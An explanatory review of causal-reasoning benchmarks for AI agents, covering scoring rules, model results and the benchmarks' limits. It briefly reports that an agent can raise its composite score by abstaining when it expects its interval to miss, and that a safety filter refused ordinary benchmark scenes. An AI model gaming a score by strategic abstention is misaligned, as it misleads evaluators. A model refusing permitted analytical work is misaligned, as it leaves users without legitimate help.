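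Some questions also ask for a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The *interval score* is the width of the range plus, if the range misses the true value, 40 times the distance by which it misses. The program divides this by the same denominator and caps the result at 10. With a true effect of 3, the denominator is 4, so an interval from 2 to 5 scores 3 / 4 = 0.75. An interval from 3.2 to 3.6 is narrower but misses by 0.2, so it scores (0.4 + 40 × 0.2) / 4 = 2.1. Lower scores are better, so an agent does best by reporting a range that reflects its actual uncertainty.

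The composite, called CausalDSScore, averages three kinds of loss, weighted by the number of questions of each kind:

- the failure rate, which is one minus the pass rate;
- the numerical loss, which combines the median error of the estimates with the average interval score;
- the loss on questions that ask for a set of variables or arrows, which was close to zero for almost every model.

A lower composite is better. The first loss can't exceed 1, but a single interval can score up to 10.

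### Results on the two exams

Leban and colleagues ran twelve models in the same scaffold, three times on each exam. The realistic exam has 100 questions, in a mix partly based on published studies and earlier benchmarks. The hard exam has 200 questions, focuses on identification and effect sizes, and mostly uses the two noisiest kinds of data. The table gives averages over the three runs.

| | Realistic: composite | Realistic: pass rate | Hard: composite | Hard: pass rate | Hard: numerical loss |
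|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.211 | 96.1% | 0.733 | 90.4% | 1.475 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.268 | 72.8% | 0.559 | 73.0% | 0.988 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.275 | 78.7% | 0.963 | 64.5% | 1.727 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.281 | 73.5% | 0.639 | 83.9% | 1.258 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.294 | 68.6% | 0.627 | 85.4% | 1.221 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.294 | 66.7% | 0.966 | 64.0% | 1.728 |
| K2-MoVA 36B | 0.300 | 72.1% | 0.967 | 71.7% | 1.972 |
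| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.354 | 81.4% | 1.136 | 65.2% | 2.237 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.385 | 76.8% | 0.950 | 78.5% | 1.886 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.392 | 66.5% | 1.337 | 57.6% | 2.640 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.560 | 81.0% | 1.416 | 69.0% | 3.171 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.662 | 59.2% | 1.594 | 47.4% | 3.249 |

GPT-6 Astra leads the realistic exam comfortably. On the hard exam it still has the best pass rate, but GLM 5.3 comes first on the composite and Astra fourth, because of how the composite weights failures and numerical answers. Failures add a penalty of about 0.05 to Astra's hard-exam composite and about 0.14 to GLM's, but numerical answers add 0.69 to Astra's and only 0.42 to GLM's. Intervals make up 59 of the 200 hard questions, compared with 14 of the 100 realistic ones, so a few intervals that miss badly hurt the composite more on the hard exam.

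GLM beat Astra in 96% of simulated redraws of the hard exam, so its lead is not due to the particular questions drawn, but it does depend on the scoring rule. If the median interval score replaces the average, Claude Fable 5.1 comes first, Astra third and GLM fourth. If models are ordered by their average rank on the three kinds of loss, Fable is first and Astra second. An agent that expects its interval to miss can also score better on the composite by refusing to answer, because wrongly abstaining counts as one failure and a bad interval can count several times as much. GLM wrongly abstained about seven times per run on the hard exam, and Astra almost never did.

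Older summaries give a different ranking. In the AI Accelerator Institute's *The causality test that humbled six AI agents*, which describes the July 2026 version, Claude Opus 4.8 leads with a composite of 0.278. The October version added stronger models, and Opus's score got worse. Its three runs on the realistic exam scored 0.276, 0.370 and 0.415, and almost all of that spread comes from two interval questions. A single run could therefore have put it anywhere from fourth to tenth in the new table. One hundred questions are also too few to separate the models ranked second to seventh on that exam.

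### Reading the graph and knowing when to stop

Nearly every model could read a causal graph from a story. On the realistic exam, 17 questions asked for the graph, and the agents recovered it perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. Three of the six misses were refusals by a safety filter. The high success rate is also good evidence that the stories convey their graphs accurately.

Working out what follows from the graph was much harder. Leban and colleagues classified the wrong answers to questions that had a definite answer. In 59% of them, models claimed that an unidentifiable effect was identifiable, and in another 19% they abstained on an answerable question.

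Most of the false claims involved an instrument. In the irrigation scene, one question was which variables an analyst must not adjust for, and the correct response was that the effect is not identifiable at all. Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave this response in all three runs. Seven other models answered in every run that the effect was identifiable by some method other than adjustment.

The models reached this wrong answer in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the problem but assumed a linear relationship that isn't in the story. Gemma 4 26B asserted that an instrument was enough. Kimi K2.6 inferred that the subsidy reveals the effect only on fields that respond to it, then guessed that the examiner wanted the textbook answer because "the problem might not be that nuanced". Kimi's error reflects its approach to test-taking more than its causal knowledge, and a different prompt might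 prevent it.

Ten of the twelve models correctly abstained more than 92% of the time on another kind of unidentifiable graph, which has a hidden confounder but no instrument, so most were not reluctant to abstain in general. The models seem to have learned that instruments solve confounding, but not which effect an instrument identifies.

Wrong abstentions mostly came from front-door scenes. In one, the question was about the part of an effect that runs through a mediator, and GLM 5.3, GPT-5.5 and K2-MoVA abstained in all three runs. They treated the hidden confounder as ruling out an answer and did not use the two-part calculation.

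Leban and colleagues also measured how often agents were right on the questions where they abstained or should have. On the realistic exam, Astra was right 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 73%, Opus 60%, GLM 46% and Gemma 29%. Opus correctly answered all the other questions counted in the pass rate, so its failures on that exam were all failures to abstain. On the hard exam, Astra was right 99% of the time, Fable 84% and Gemini 48%. Abstaining is the correct response to only 16 questions on the realistic exam and 56 on the hard one, so the figures for the hard exam are more reliable.

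On unidentifiable questions in the hard exam, agents that wrongly gave an answer did more work than those that correctly abstained, using a median of 116,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) compared with 26,000. The agents that answered often ran a full analysis to estimate something that the data could not determine. Astra typically wrote one script and submitted its result.

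The wording of a problem also had some influence. In a separate experiment, two models worked on ten problems, each presented as four stories with the same numbers and graph. Kimi K2.6's results changed substantially between stories on one problem, and Qwen 3.6 35B's changed substantially on three. On a front-door problem, both models abstained for the same two stories and attempted an estimate for the other two. The effect was equally identifiable in all four, so something in the two stories without estimates probably led the models to abstain.

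### Intervals that are too narrow

A well-calibrated agent's 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. Across both exams, the agents submitted 2,231 usable intervals for causal effects, and only 39% contained the true value. Coverage was 79% with clean data and 29% with the noisiest data. GLM 5.3's intervals had the highest coverage, and those from GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B had the lowest.

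The agents' methods were mostly standard. Nearly all the scripts behind failed answers used the calibration file, and 95% of them computed the interval with a textbook formula or by resampling the data. Successful answers used similar methods. Many answers probably failed because their scripts reconstructed the noisy variables and then treated the reconstructions as exact, which leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

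Leban and colleagues conclude that most of these answers were accurate but overconfident. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the true value by their standard, and the typical interval would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include that value.

That standard is lenient for small effects, however. In one front-door scene, the true effect was −0.121, but Fable estimated −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and described the effect as essentially null. The estimate was a seventh of the true size. It still counted as acceptable because the program divides the error by one plus the size of the true effect, which gave a normalised error of 0.09. Noise in the readings had flattened the relationship between the variables, and all eight leading models missed the true value in every run. A wider interval would have helped, but a better correction for the noise would have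 helped more. Some of the 72% are therefore poor estimates as well as overconfident ones.

### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

Two measures show whether an agent is consistent, which an average pass rate doesn't. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k do.

Suppose two agents each take a ten-question exam ten times, and both average 70%. The first always gets the same seven questions right and the same three wrong, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 70%. The second gets each question right in seven of its ten attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three of those ten attempts. Only one consists of three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Thirty-five consist of three successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%.

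pass^k matters more to an analyst who needs the agent because they don't know the answer, since they can't pick out the second agent's good attempts without an answer key.

Over the three runs of the hard exam, Astra succeeded at least once on 95% of the questions in a fixed set and every time on 87%. For GLM the figures were 90% and 68%, and for Gemma 75% and 32%. The models differed much more in how many questions they succeeded on every time than in how many they succeeded on at least once.

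Leban and colleagues then had Astra, GLM and Qwen 3.6 35B each attempt 45 questions ten times. On questions with a definite answer, Astra's pass@k and pass^k stayed close together as k increased. For GLM and Qwen, the two were far apart by k = 5, because pass@k approached Astra's level while pass^k fell. Both models could often find the right answer, but not reliably. Astra's weak point was again its intervals, whose worst scores worsened rapidly with more runs.

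In one realistic-exam scene with a true effect of 0.42, Opus estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs. The data contained almost no comparable treated and untreated cases, so the estimate depended on which adjustment method the agent chose. An analyst who ran the agent several times would see the disagreement and have good reason to distrust all three estimates.

Agreement between runs or models is less informative. When a model submitted a materially wrong number or interval on an answerable question, it did so in all three runs about half the time. In the front-door scene with the effect of −0.121, eight models gave roughly the same misleading answer, so comparing models would not have exposed the error either.

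### What the exams leave open

The worlds are artificial, and nobody has rated the stories or data for realism. Real datasets come with ambiguous documentation and undocumented choices, and there is no generator to check for which variables matter. Agents in CausalDS also can't collect new data, unlike agents in interactive tests. A high score shows that an agent can analyse a well-specified problem, which is necessary but not sufficient for work on real studies.

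The share of unanswerable questions is artificial too. In the real-world sources that Leban and colleagues used as a guide, 99.6% of effects were identifiable, partly because researchers rarely publish questions they couldn't answer. The exams therefore measure how agents respond to unanswerable questions, but not how often agents would encounter them in practice.

The rule for abstention is also stricter than ordinary practice. An economist with the irrigation data might report the 5-tonne effect on fields that respond to the subsidy, or a range for all fields. Either would be useful, but CausalDS credits neither when the question asks for the average effect on all fields. Leban and colleagues acknowledge that the abstention score partly measures whether an agent adopts the benchmark's standard.

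Anthropic's safety filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on some realistic-exam scenes, and the program counted these refusals as failures, which distorted the model's results. Before assembling the hard exam, the researchers tried 686 candidate scenes on Fable and removed the 67 that triggered a refusal. This change partly explains Fable's rise from fifth place to second.

Leban and colleagues report no results from human analysts. Only 39% of the 95% intervals contained the true value, which is poor, but statisticians given the same noisy readings and calibration rows might also produce intervals that are too narrow. They might also make the same mistake with the instrument. Until some statisticians take the same test, Astra's 96.1% can be compared with other models' results but not with experts'.

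## Recovering the design of published studies: CausalReasoningBenchmark

CausalReasoningBenchmark tests whether an agent can work out how published researchers got a causal answer from real data. Sawarni and colleagues assembled 174 questions about 139 datasets. Of these questions, 120 come from 73 political science papers and 54 from three textbooks on causal inference. (RWE-bench, which a later section describes, sets a similar task with medical studies.)

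The papers come from three earlier projects in which researchers reanalysed large numbers of published studies. Sawarni and colleagues kept only papers with a clear, defensible design and enough documentation to reconstruct the analysis. Every question therefore has an answer, unlike in CausalDS, where an agent sometimes has to abstain.

### What the agent has to produce

For each question, the agent gets a data file and a description of the study and its variables. It has to return an estimate of the effect with a standard error, and also a full research design, which consists of:

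- the strategy, such as instrumental variables;
- the estimand;
- the treatment and outcome variables;
- the controls, meaning the variables to adjust for;
- details that only some strategies need, such as the instrument or a cutoff.

A program compares each entry with a reference design. Most entries must match exactly. The controls can vary, but they must include a minimal set sufficient for identification and exclude every variable on a list of bad controls, such as mediators and colliders. The design counts as correct only if every entry passes.

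### Four research designs

Every question but one uses one of four designs for data in which the treatment was not randomly assigned. In the formulas below, D is the treatment, Y is the outcome and E means an average.

*Conditional exogeneity* (40 questions) is the assumption behind the kidney-stone calculation:

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ D | X

Y(1) and Y(0) are a subject's outcomes with and without the treatment, and ⊥ means "is independent of". This means that, among patients with stones of the same size, the choice of operation is unrelated to how well a patient would do after either one. The adjustment formula then gives the average effect. A single unmeasured confounder, such as the surgeon's experience, can make this estimate wrong. The other three designs can allow for some unmeasured confounders.

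*Instrumental variables* (22 questions) use a variable Z that changes the treatment:

LATE = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how two variables move together. For a yes-or-no instrument, the formula reduces to the division in the irrigation example (3 / 0.6 = 5 tonnes). The usual conditions for an instrument must hold, and no subjects can do the opposite of what it encourages, such as farmers who irrigate only if they are refused the subsidy. The result is the local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect among *compliers*, the subjects whose treatment the instrument changes.

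*Regression discontinuity* (44 questions) relies on a cutoff. One study in the benchmark measures the advantage of incumbency in Japanese elections. A candidate who barely wins becomes the incumbent and one who barely loses does not, although the two are probably much alike. With X as the winning margin and c as the cutoff (here, zero), the effect is the jump in later success at the cutoff:

Effect at the cutoff = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

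The analyst assumes that average outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cutoff if the treatment had not changed there. In a "fuzzy" version, crossing the cutoff only makes the treatment more likely, so the analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the probability of treatment, much as in an instrumental-variable analysis.

*Difference-in-differences* (67 questions) compares changes over time in two groups:

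Effect on the treated = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Another study in the benchmark examines how gender quotas in parliament affect spending on public health. Suppose that health's share of the budget rose from 10% to 13% in countries that adopted quotas, and from 9% to 10% elsewhere. The estimated effect would be (13 − 10) − (10 − 9) = 2 percentage points. This estimate relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without quotas, health's share would have risen by the same 1 point in the countries that adopted them. A weaker version of the assumption requires parallel trends only among countries that are alike in certain characteristics, which the analysis then controls for.

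### Does voting become a habit?

In *Is Voting Habit Forming?*, Coppock and Green (2016) studied whether voting in one election makes people more likely to vote in later ones. Comparing past voters with past non-voters can't settle this, because people who care about politics tend to vote every time.

They therefore used an experiment in Michigan. Before the municipal elections of November 2007, researchers randomly assigned households to receive no letter or one of three letters urging them to vote. One letter appealed to civic duty, one listed the household's voting record from 2005, and one listed its record from 2006.

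The benchmark's question is how voting in November affected the chance of voting in the January 2008 presidential primary, for people whose November turnout the letters changed. In the reference design, voting in November is the treatment, voting in January is the outcome, the letter is the instrument, and the estimand is the LATE. Using the letter as the treatment would give the effect of getting a letter rather than the effect of voting. This mistake would be easy to make, because the researchers randomised the letter and its column in the data file is named "treatmen".

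In the control group, 28.2% voted in November. The letter with the 2005 record raised turnout by 5.0 percentage points, and Coppock and Green's results imply that it raised January turnout by about 1.87 points. If the letter influenced January turnout only by getting people to vote in November, the whole January increase must come from the 5.0% who voted because of it:

Effect of voting = 1.87 / 5.0 = 0.37

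So voting in November made these people about 37 percentage points more likely to vote in January.

The letter might also have affected turnout in January directly, if people still remembered it. To test for this, the researchers sent some recipients a reminder just before the November 2008 general election. The reminder changed turnout by 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. This is some evidence against a direct effect, but the original letter was only two months old in January 2008, so its direct effect could have been stronger then.

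Even with the right design, there is more than one reasonable answer. Using only the letter with the 2006 voting record gives an effect of 0.298, while using all three letters gives 0.336, with a standard error of 0.067. If 0.336 is the reference answer, an agent that used only the 2006 letter would be off by about 11%. The civic-duty letter alone gives 0.180, but with a standard error of 0.466, because it raised November turnout by only 1.4 points and dividing by such a small effect magnifies the noise.

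The question's wording also makes the task easier than the original research. It refers to the study's "experimental encouragement" and to the people whose turnout it changed, which suggests an instrumental variable to an informed reader. The estimand would be ambiguous without this wording, but a political scientist who wonders whether voting is a habit does not have it at the start.

### How GPT-5.3 did

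Sawarni and colleagues tested one model, GPT-5.3 with reasoning, and let it run Python code on the data. GPT-5.3 is older than the best models in the CausalDS exams, so a current model might well do better.

| Design | Strategy right | Whole design right | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 63 of 67 (94.0%) | 40 of 67 (59.7%) | 9.7% |
| Instrumental variables | 19 of 22 (86.4%) | 8 of 22 (36.4%) | 50.1% |
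| Conditional exogeneity | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 4.0% |
| Regression discontinuity | 42 of 44 (95.5%) | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 21.0% |
| All, including one randomised trial | 141 of 174 (81.0%) | 66 of 174 (37.9%) | 13.5% |

The 37.9% is low partly because a design has to be right on several entries at once. The model got the outcome right in 96.0% of cases, the strategy-specific details in 90.8%, the treatment in 87.4%, the estimand in 74.7% and the controls in 70.7%. If mistakes in these entries and in the strategy were independent, only about 33% of designs would be entirely right.

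Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the model's main difficulty is specifying the details of a design, rather than recognising the type of design or doing the computation. But two rows of the table are odd. In conditional exogeneity, the model produced its most accurate estimates even though it usually chose the wrong strategy. In regression discontinuity, it almost never got the whole design right, although it nearly always chose the right strategy.

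### Good estimates from "wrong" designs

Of the 174 estimates, 145 fell inside the reference answer's 95% confidence interval. Only 66 designs were entirely right, so at least 79 of those 145 estimates came from designs that the program had marked at least partly wrong.

Some of the checks don't affect the calculation, so an agent can misname the estimand and still compute the right number. Leaving out a required control also changes the estimate little if that variable barely affects the treatment or the outcome. Of the 40 answers for conditional exogeneity, 24 had the wrong strategy, but half of the 40 estimates were within about 4% of the reference. So at least four of the answers with the wrong strategy were that close.

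The interval is also lenient when the reference estimate is imprecise. For the voting question, an estimate of 0.336 with a standard error of 0.067 gives an interval from about 0.20 to 0.47. An answer of 0.21 would fall inside it despite being more than a third too low. The scoring program also has an option to multiply an estimate by a factor such as 0.01 or 10 if that brings it closer to the reference. This avoids penalizing an answer that gives five percentage points as 5 instead of 0.05, but it could also hide a tenfold error.

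On the stricter question of whether the effect differs from zero, the model's result and the reference result differed in about one case in five, which would often change a paper's conclusion. The two results were statistically significant in opposite directions in only two cases.

The estimates were least accurate for instrumental variables, where dividing by the instrument's small effect on the treatment can magnify any difference in method. In regression discontinuity, some of the error probably comes from choosing how much data to include on each side of the cutoff. Careful analysts also differ on this choice.

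### How many of the failures are real?

The program marked 108 designs wrong, and two kinds of mistake account for many of them.

In 28 of the 44 regression-discontinuity questions, the model chose the right strategy but called the estimand a local average treatment effect (LATE). The answer key calls it a conditional average treatment effect (CATE) because it is the average effect for cases at the cutoff. Sawarni and colleagues think the model confused this effect with the effect on compliers that an instrument identifies. But many economists also call the effect at a cutoff a LATE, using "local" to mean close to the cutoff. When the cutoff fully determines treatment, every case there is a complier, so both names refer to the same effect.

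Coppock and Green use the term "complier average causal effect" (another name for the LATE) both for their letters and for a comparison of people just old enough and just too young to vote. The age comparison is a fuzzy design because many people who are old enough don't vote, so the term fits it exactly. The label alone can't show whether GPT-5.3 misunderstood the estimand. Asking the model which cases the effect applied to would have been a better test.

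In another 24 cases, the model attributed data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP) to a randomised trial. The original study was a randomised trial of support, including home visits by specialists, for premature babies with low birth weight. In 2011, however, the statistician Jennifer Hill adapted it to test methods for observational data. She removed a non-random part of the treated group, the children of non-white mothers, and simulated the outcomes. The model's answer was correct for the original study but not for the modified data, which need adjustment for differences between the treated and untreated groups.

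Sawarni and colleagues attribute the model's error to the word "assignment" in the question. The description of the data lists 25 characteristics measured at the start and doesn't mention randomisation. Comparing the treated and untreated children on those characteristics, a routine check in any trial, could have revealed the error. Still, all 24 questions are about the same programme, so the model lost the 14 percentage points largely through one misreading.

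Forgiving both kinds of mistake would raise the number of correct designs from 66 to at most 66 + 28 + 24 = 118, or 68%. The true figure would be lower because 45% of the failed designs had more than one type of error. For instance, of the 28 conditional-exogeneity designs that failed, 24 had the wrong strategy and about 20 had the wrong controls, so at least 16 had both faults. Those designs would still fail if the program accepted "randomised trial" but still checked the controls.

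There is also little reason to excuse the IHDP mistake, because treating the altered data as a trial could bias the estimate. Excusing only the 28 regression-discontinuity labels gives a fairer upper limit of 94 correct designs, or 54%.

Other failures clearly went beyond naming. In one study, researchers tested whether growing up with more sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles. Parents may decide whether to have another child based on the sexes of those they already have, so the share of sisters in a family isn't random. They therefore used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, because it is close to random. GPT-5.3 found the right treatment and outcome but missed the instrument and assumed conditional exogeneity instead.

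### Only one reference design

The gender-quota study shows how hard it can be to tell whether a design is wrong. On two of its questions, GPT-5.3 used no controls, whereas the reference design adjusts for earlier country characteristics such as foreign aid and trade. GPT-5.3's design therefore assumes that spending trends would have been parallel even among countries that differed in these ways. This is a stronger and perhaps worse assumption, but the data can't prove it false because nobody can observe what the countries with quotas would have spent without them.

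The program has only one reference design per question, so it counts any difference from that design as an error, apart from the permitted variation in controls. It would also give full marks to an agent that reproduced a published design with a hidden flaw. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that some questions have several defensible designs and suggest that future versions could accept more than one. Experts also often make different choices when they analyse the same data, as described in a later section on many-analyst studies.

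The 37.9% therefore measures agreement with particular researchers as well as skill in causal reasoning. Sawarni and colleagues report no scores for people, so it isn't clear how often a political scientist who hadn't read the original papers would reconstruct the same designs.

### Two related benchmarks

*Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did include a human comparison. Its benchmark, QRData, has 411 questions about 195 data files. Of these questions, 269 are causal and the rest are statistical. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 3% of the reference. GPT-4 scored 57.9% with a code interpreter, while three graduate students averaged 76.0% on a random sample of 50 questions. On causal questions alone, GPT-4 scored 46.8% and the students 68.8%.

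The students had taken relevant courses but were not experts, and GPT-4 is now more than three years old. We can therefore infer little from the comparison about current models or professional analysts.

On multiple-choice causal questions, GPT-4's score rose from 50.7% to 60.0% when it couldn't see the data file, and Gemini Pro's rose from 45.4% to 48.8%. These models had useful medical knowledge but stopped relying on it once they had numbers to analyse. In one case, GPT-4 had to say whether one pinched spinal nerve caused another on the opposite side of the body. It correctly answered that neither caused the other when it had no data, but when given the data, it calculated how often patients with one condition also had the other and wrongly inferred a cause.

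QRData requires only a final answer, and some of its questions specify the method to use. *CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, removes these hints from a set of QRData questions and adds questions from published studies and simulated data, for a total of more than 300. It scores the choice of method and variables separately from the estimate, which must be within 5% of the reference.

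GPT-5-mini's average F1 score for choosing the right method was 54.0 out of 100 on published studies, compared with 82.0 on the QRData questions and 81.8 on simulated data. OpenAI's o3 scored 64.6 on published studies. The four OpenAI models that Acharya and colleagues compared on those studies nearly always found the right outcome, but chose the right controls only about half the time. The models often fell back on ordinary regression, as GPT-5.3 did when it missed the sibling instrument and assumed conditional exogeneity. Results on both benchmarks suggest that choosing controls is a common weakness, even allowing for disputable answer keys.

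### Recognising famous datasets

All three benchmarks use published material, so a model may be able to reproduce a study's design or result from its training data. Sawarni and colleagues used AI to check their questions for clues that might reveal the answers, but this doesn't prevent a model from recognising a study. The IHDP data are especially well known. Hill built her simulations around an average effect of 4, and the answer to Acharya and colleagues' sample IHDP question is 4.0. A model that had memorised this number could give a good estimate with a poor design or no analysis.

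Liu and colleagues tested GPT models and Llama 2 for signs that they had been trained on QRData and concluded that this was unlikely. But their test looked for memorised text, and a model can learn about a famous dataset from the many papers that discuss it. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential* gives a reason for caution.

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4, given only part of some existing causal-graph benchmarks, filled in the rest almost perfectly. Those benchmarks contain causal graphs rather than effect estimates, so the result may not apply to questions like the one about voting.

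GPT-5-mini scored higher on textbook and famous datasets than on published studies, possibly because published studies are harder. They have more variables, messier data and more complicated designs. The gap need not be due to memorisation, since the model did equally well on simulated data, which it can't have memorised.

Recognising a dataset can also mislead a model. If GPT-5.3 remembered that the IHDP was a randomised trial, this would explain why it used a trial's design on Hill's altered version of the data, in which treatment is no longer randomised.

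## Choosing experiments on a hidden system: ACED and CausalGame

In the tests described so far, someone else had decided which data to collect. An agent that can run experiments has to decide what to test, which is the hard part, but its analysis is often easier. If it sets a variable itself, no confounder can influence that setting, so comparing two averages may be enough.

Suppose a factory has 25 controls and an investigator has time for 15 experiments. That isn't enough to test each control on its own, let alone all 300 possible pairs. Changing many controls at once tests more of them, but if output rises, the investigator can't tell which change was responsible. The investigator has to guess what is worth testing, revise the guess after each result, and decide when to stop.

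### A failing greenhouse

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives agents two kinds of task. In ACED-Repair, a production system such as a greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward has started to perform badly, and the agent has to find the cause and recommend a fix. A hidden structural causal model determines the result of every experiment.

One greenhouse irrigates its plants about 12.1 times a day, but the best rate is 25.6. The shortfall stops the plants from absorbing micronutrients, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. The agent isn't told any of this. It gets a report on when the losses began, along with a list of about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Irrigation is a "lever", a control that acts on the cause. Three other controls relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, three reduce the yield at high doses, and many do nothing. Canopy temperature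 and soil moisture are decoys that correlate with yield only because of a hidden difference between groups of plants.

The names and units are realistic, but the program assigns the roles at random, so irrigation might do nothing in another greenhouse. Knowledge of horticulture would therefore be of little use, and the agent has to rely on experiments.

On each turn, the agent can do one of four things:

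- measure 400 units as they currently run;
- set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400 units;
- run Python code on the data collected so far;
- submit a fix and a causal account.

The first two count as experiments, and the agent gets 15 of them. It sees only the result of its last action and its own notes from the previous turn, although its code can still use the earlier data.

### Scoring the fix and the explanation

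The program scores the fix by simulating it on the true objective, which the agent never sees. During the investigation the agent sees only a reported outcome, and in some worlds the two differ. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the fix achieves:

B(â) = max(0, [U(â) − U(∅)] / [U(a\*) − U(∅)])

Here U is the average true objective, â is the agent's fix, ∅ means changing nothing, and a\* is the best fix that a search with full access to the model could find. A fix passes if B is at least 0.9.

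In the greenhouse, the best irrigation rate raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. If that is the best possible fix, the available improvement is 350 grams. Suppose an agent recommends 20 irrigations a day and the yield reaches 970. Then B = (970 − 690) / 350 = 0.8, and the fix fails even though the agent found the right control. To pass, the fix would have to raise the yield to at least 1,005.

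The causal account gets a separate score, the average of several items. The agent must name a signal that marks the hidden cause (here, dead leaf tissue), list the decoys, and state whether each lever raises or lowers the true objective. The score for the decoys is the number of correct names divided by the number of names that appear in either the agent's list or the true one.

Suppose irrigation is the only lever, and the agent's only mistake is leaving out one of the two decoys. It scores (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83, which passes the threshold of 0.8. If it also listed a signal that isn't a decoy, its decoy score would fall to 1/3 and its total to 0.78, which fails. The program accepts a world only if both the fix and the account pass.

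### Traps and double faults

Each world has one of nine hidden structures, designed so that acting on correlations without testing them usually fails. For six of these structures, the table gives the share of worlds that each of two models fixed, regardless of its explanation.

| Structure | What the agent has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trap | Ignore a control that changes only the reported outcome | 78% | 72% |
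| Dose window | Find a dose that is neither too low nor too high | 72% | 37% |
| Synergy pair | Combine two controls that do little separately | 61% | 3% |
| Confounded reversal | Move a control against its correlation with the outcome | 56% | 38% |
| Competing causes | Fix two independent causes | 6% | 2% |
| Hidden subtype | Treat only the subgroup that benefits, and fix a second cause | 6% | 0% |

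Opus's figures come from 60 worlds per structure. Astra's come from six worlds that it attempted three times each, so 6% is one success in 18 attempts.

In a surrogate trap, a control might raise a yield sensor's reading without increasing the harvest. An agent that optimises the reading would recommend a useless fix. Both models usually avoided this mistake.

Competing causes were much harder. If poor irrigation and poor lighting each account for half of a loss, fixing only one gives B = 0.5. In a hidden-subtype world, a treatment might help one variety of plant and harm another, so the agent has to recommend it only for plants with a certain marker. Opus wrote the correct policy for the subgroups in three worlds but left out the fix for the other cause each time. Both structures require fixes for two causes, and agents tended to stop after finding one.

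### Frontier models against a simple script

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on 54 worlds and ran the three leading models three times each. The program accepted 43% of GPT-6 Astra's answers, 32% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 17% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. Astra's lead over Sol is uncertain, because Sol's three runs scored 43%, 22% and 31%.

The researchers also wrote a script that uses no language model. It measures one batch, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and searches for the best dose of the one or two that worked best. The script fixed 51% of the worlds, compared with 53% for Astra. On the full set of 540 worlds, the script fixed 52.8% and Opus fixed 36.5%.

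A correlation can justify testing a fix even when it doesn't justify recommending one. The script tests the top-ranked control and, if it has no effect, moves on to the next. It never fixed a world with competing causes or a hidden subtype, so it must have fixed about two-thirds of the others. Its explanations were poor, which is one reason to score explanations separately from fixes.

The script also has the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, while the agents depend on their notes. When the researchers showed Astra its full history on every turn, its fix rate rose from 50% in its first run to 65%, and its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Sol's results barely changed. ACED-Repair scores therefore partly measure how well a model keeps notes, a research skill distinct from causal reasoning.

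### Where investigations stop

Because the program can simulate any combination of controls, it can also check whether an agent ever tried a working fix. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which agents reached each milestone, using each model's first run.

| | Tested a true lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
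|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Astra and Sol nearly always tested a relevant control, but in about half of the worlds they didn't find the right dose or the second control that the fix needed. (Sol's figure rises from 44 to 50 because an agent can recommend a combination it never ran.) Opus more often failed earlier. In many worlds it never tested a relevant control alone, or tested one only in the wrong direction. Misleading correlations could explain some of this. If growers had increased irrigation mainly where plants were already failing, more irrigation would be correlated with lower yields, and an agent might only try reducing it.

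Agents that ran a working fix usually recognised it as one, and went on to recommend it 95% of the time. They had more trouble explaining it, and gave an acceptable causal account for only 55% of working fixes.

Chen and colleagues caution that the milestones can't distinguish poor causal reasoning from poor statistics or an inefficient search. The experiment budget matters for some models. Opus's acceptance rate rose from 17% with 15 experiments to 30% with 30.

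### When the question is already posed

ACED-Query also lets agents request data and run interventions, but it specifies what they must find out. In one task, the agent had to speed up the detection of disorders without increasing the false-positive burden. The right answer was an expanded metabolic panel, which raised early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% with almost no change in that burden.

On simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether one variable affects another, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% in at least one scaffold. In a harder set, agents must list all the causes or effects of a variable, or make decisions like the one about the panel. Opus 5.5 scored 94% on this set, and a script designed for the task scored 96%. These scores are slightly inflated because the correct answer to seven of the ten list questions is an empty list.

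Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the harder set, but the program accepted only 2% of its repairs. Knowing which comparison to make seems to help the model a great deal. But ACED-Query's worlds are also simpler, with no hidden variables and only a few values per variable, which may explain some of the gap.

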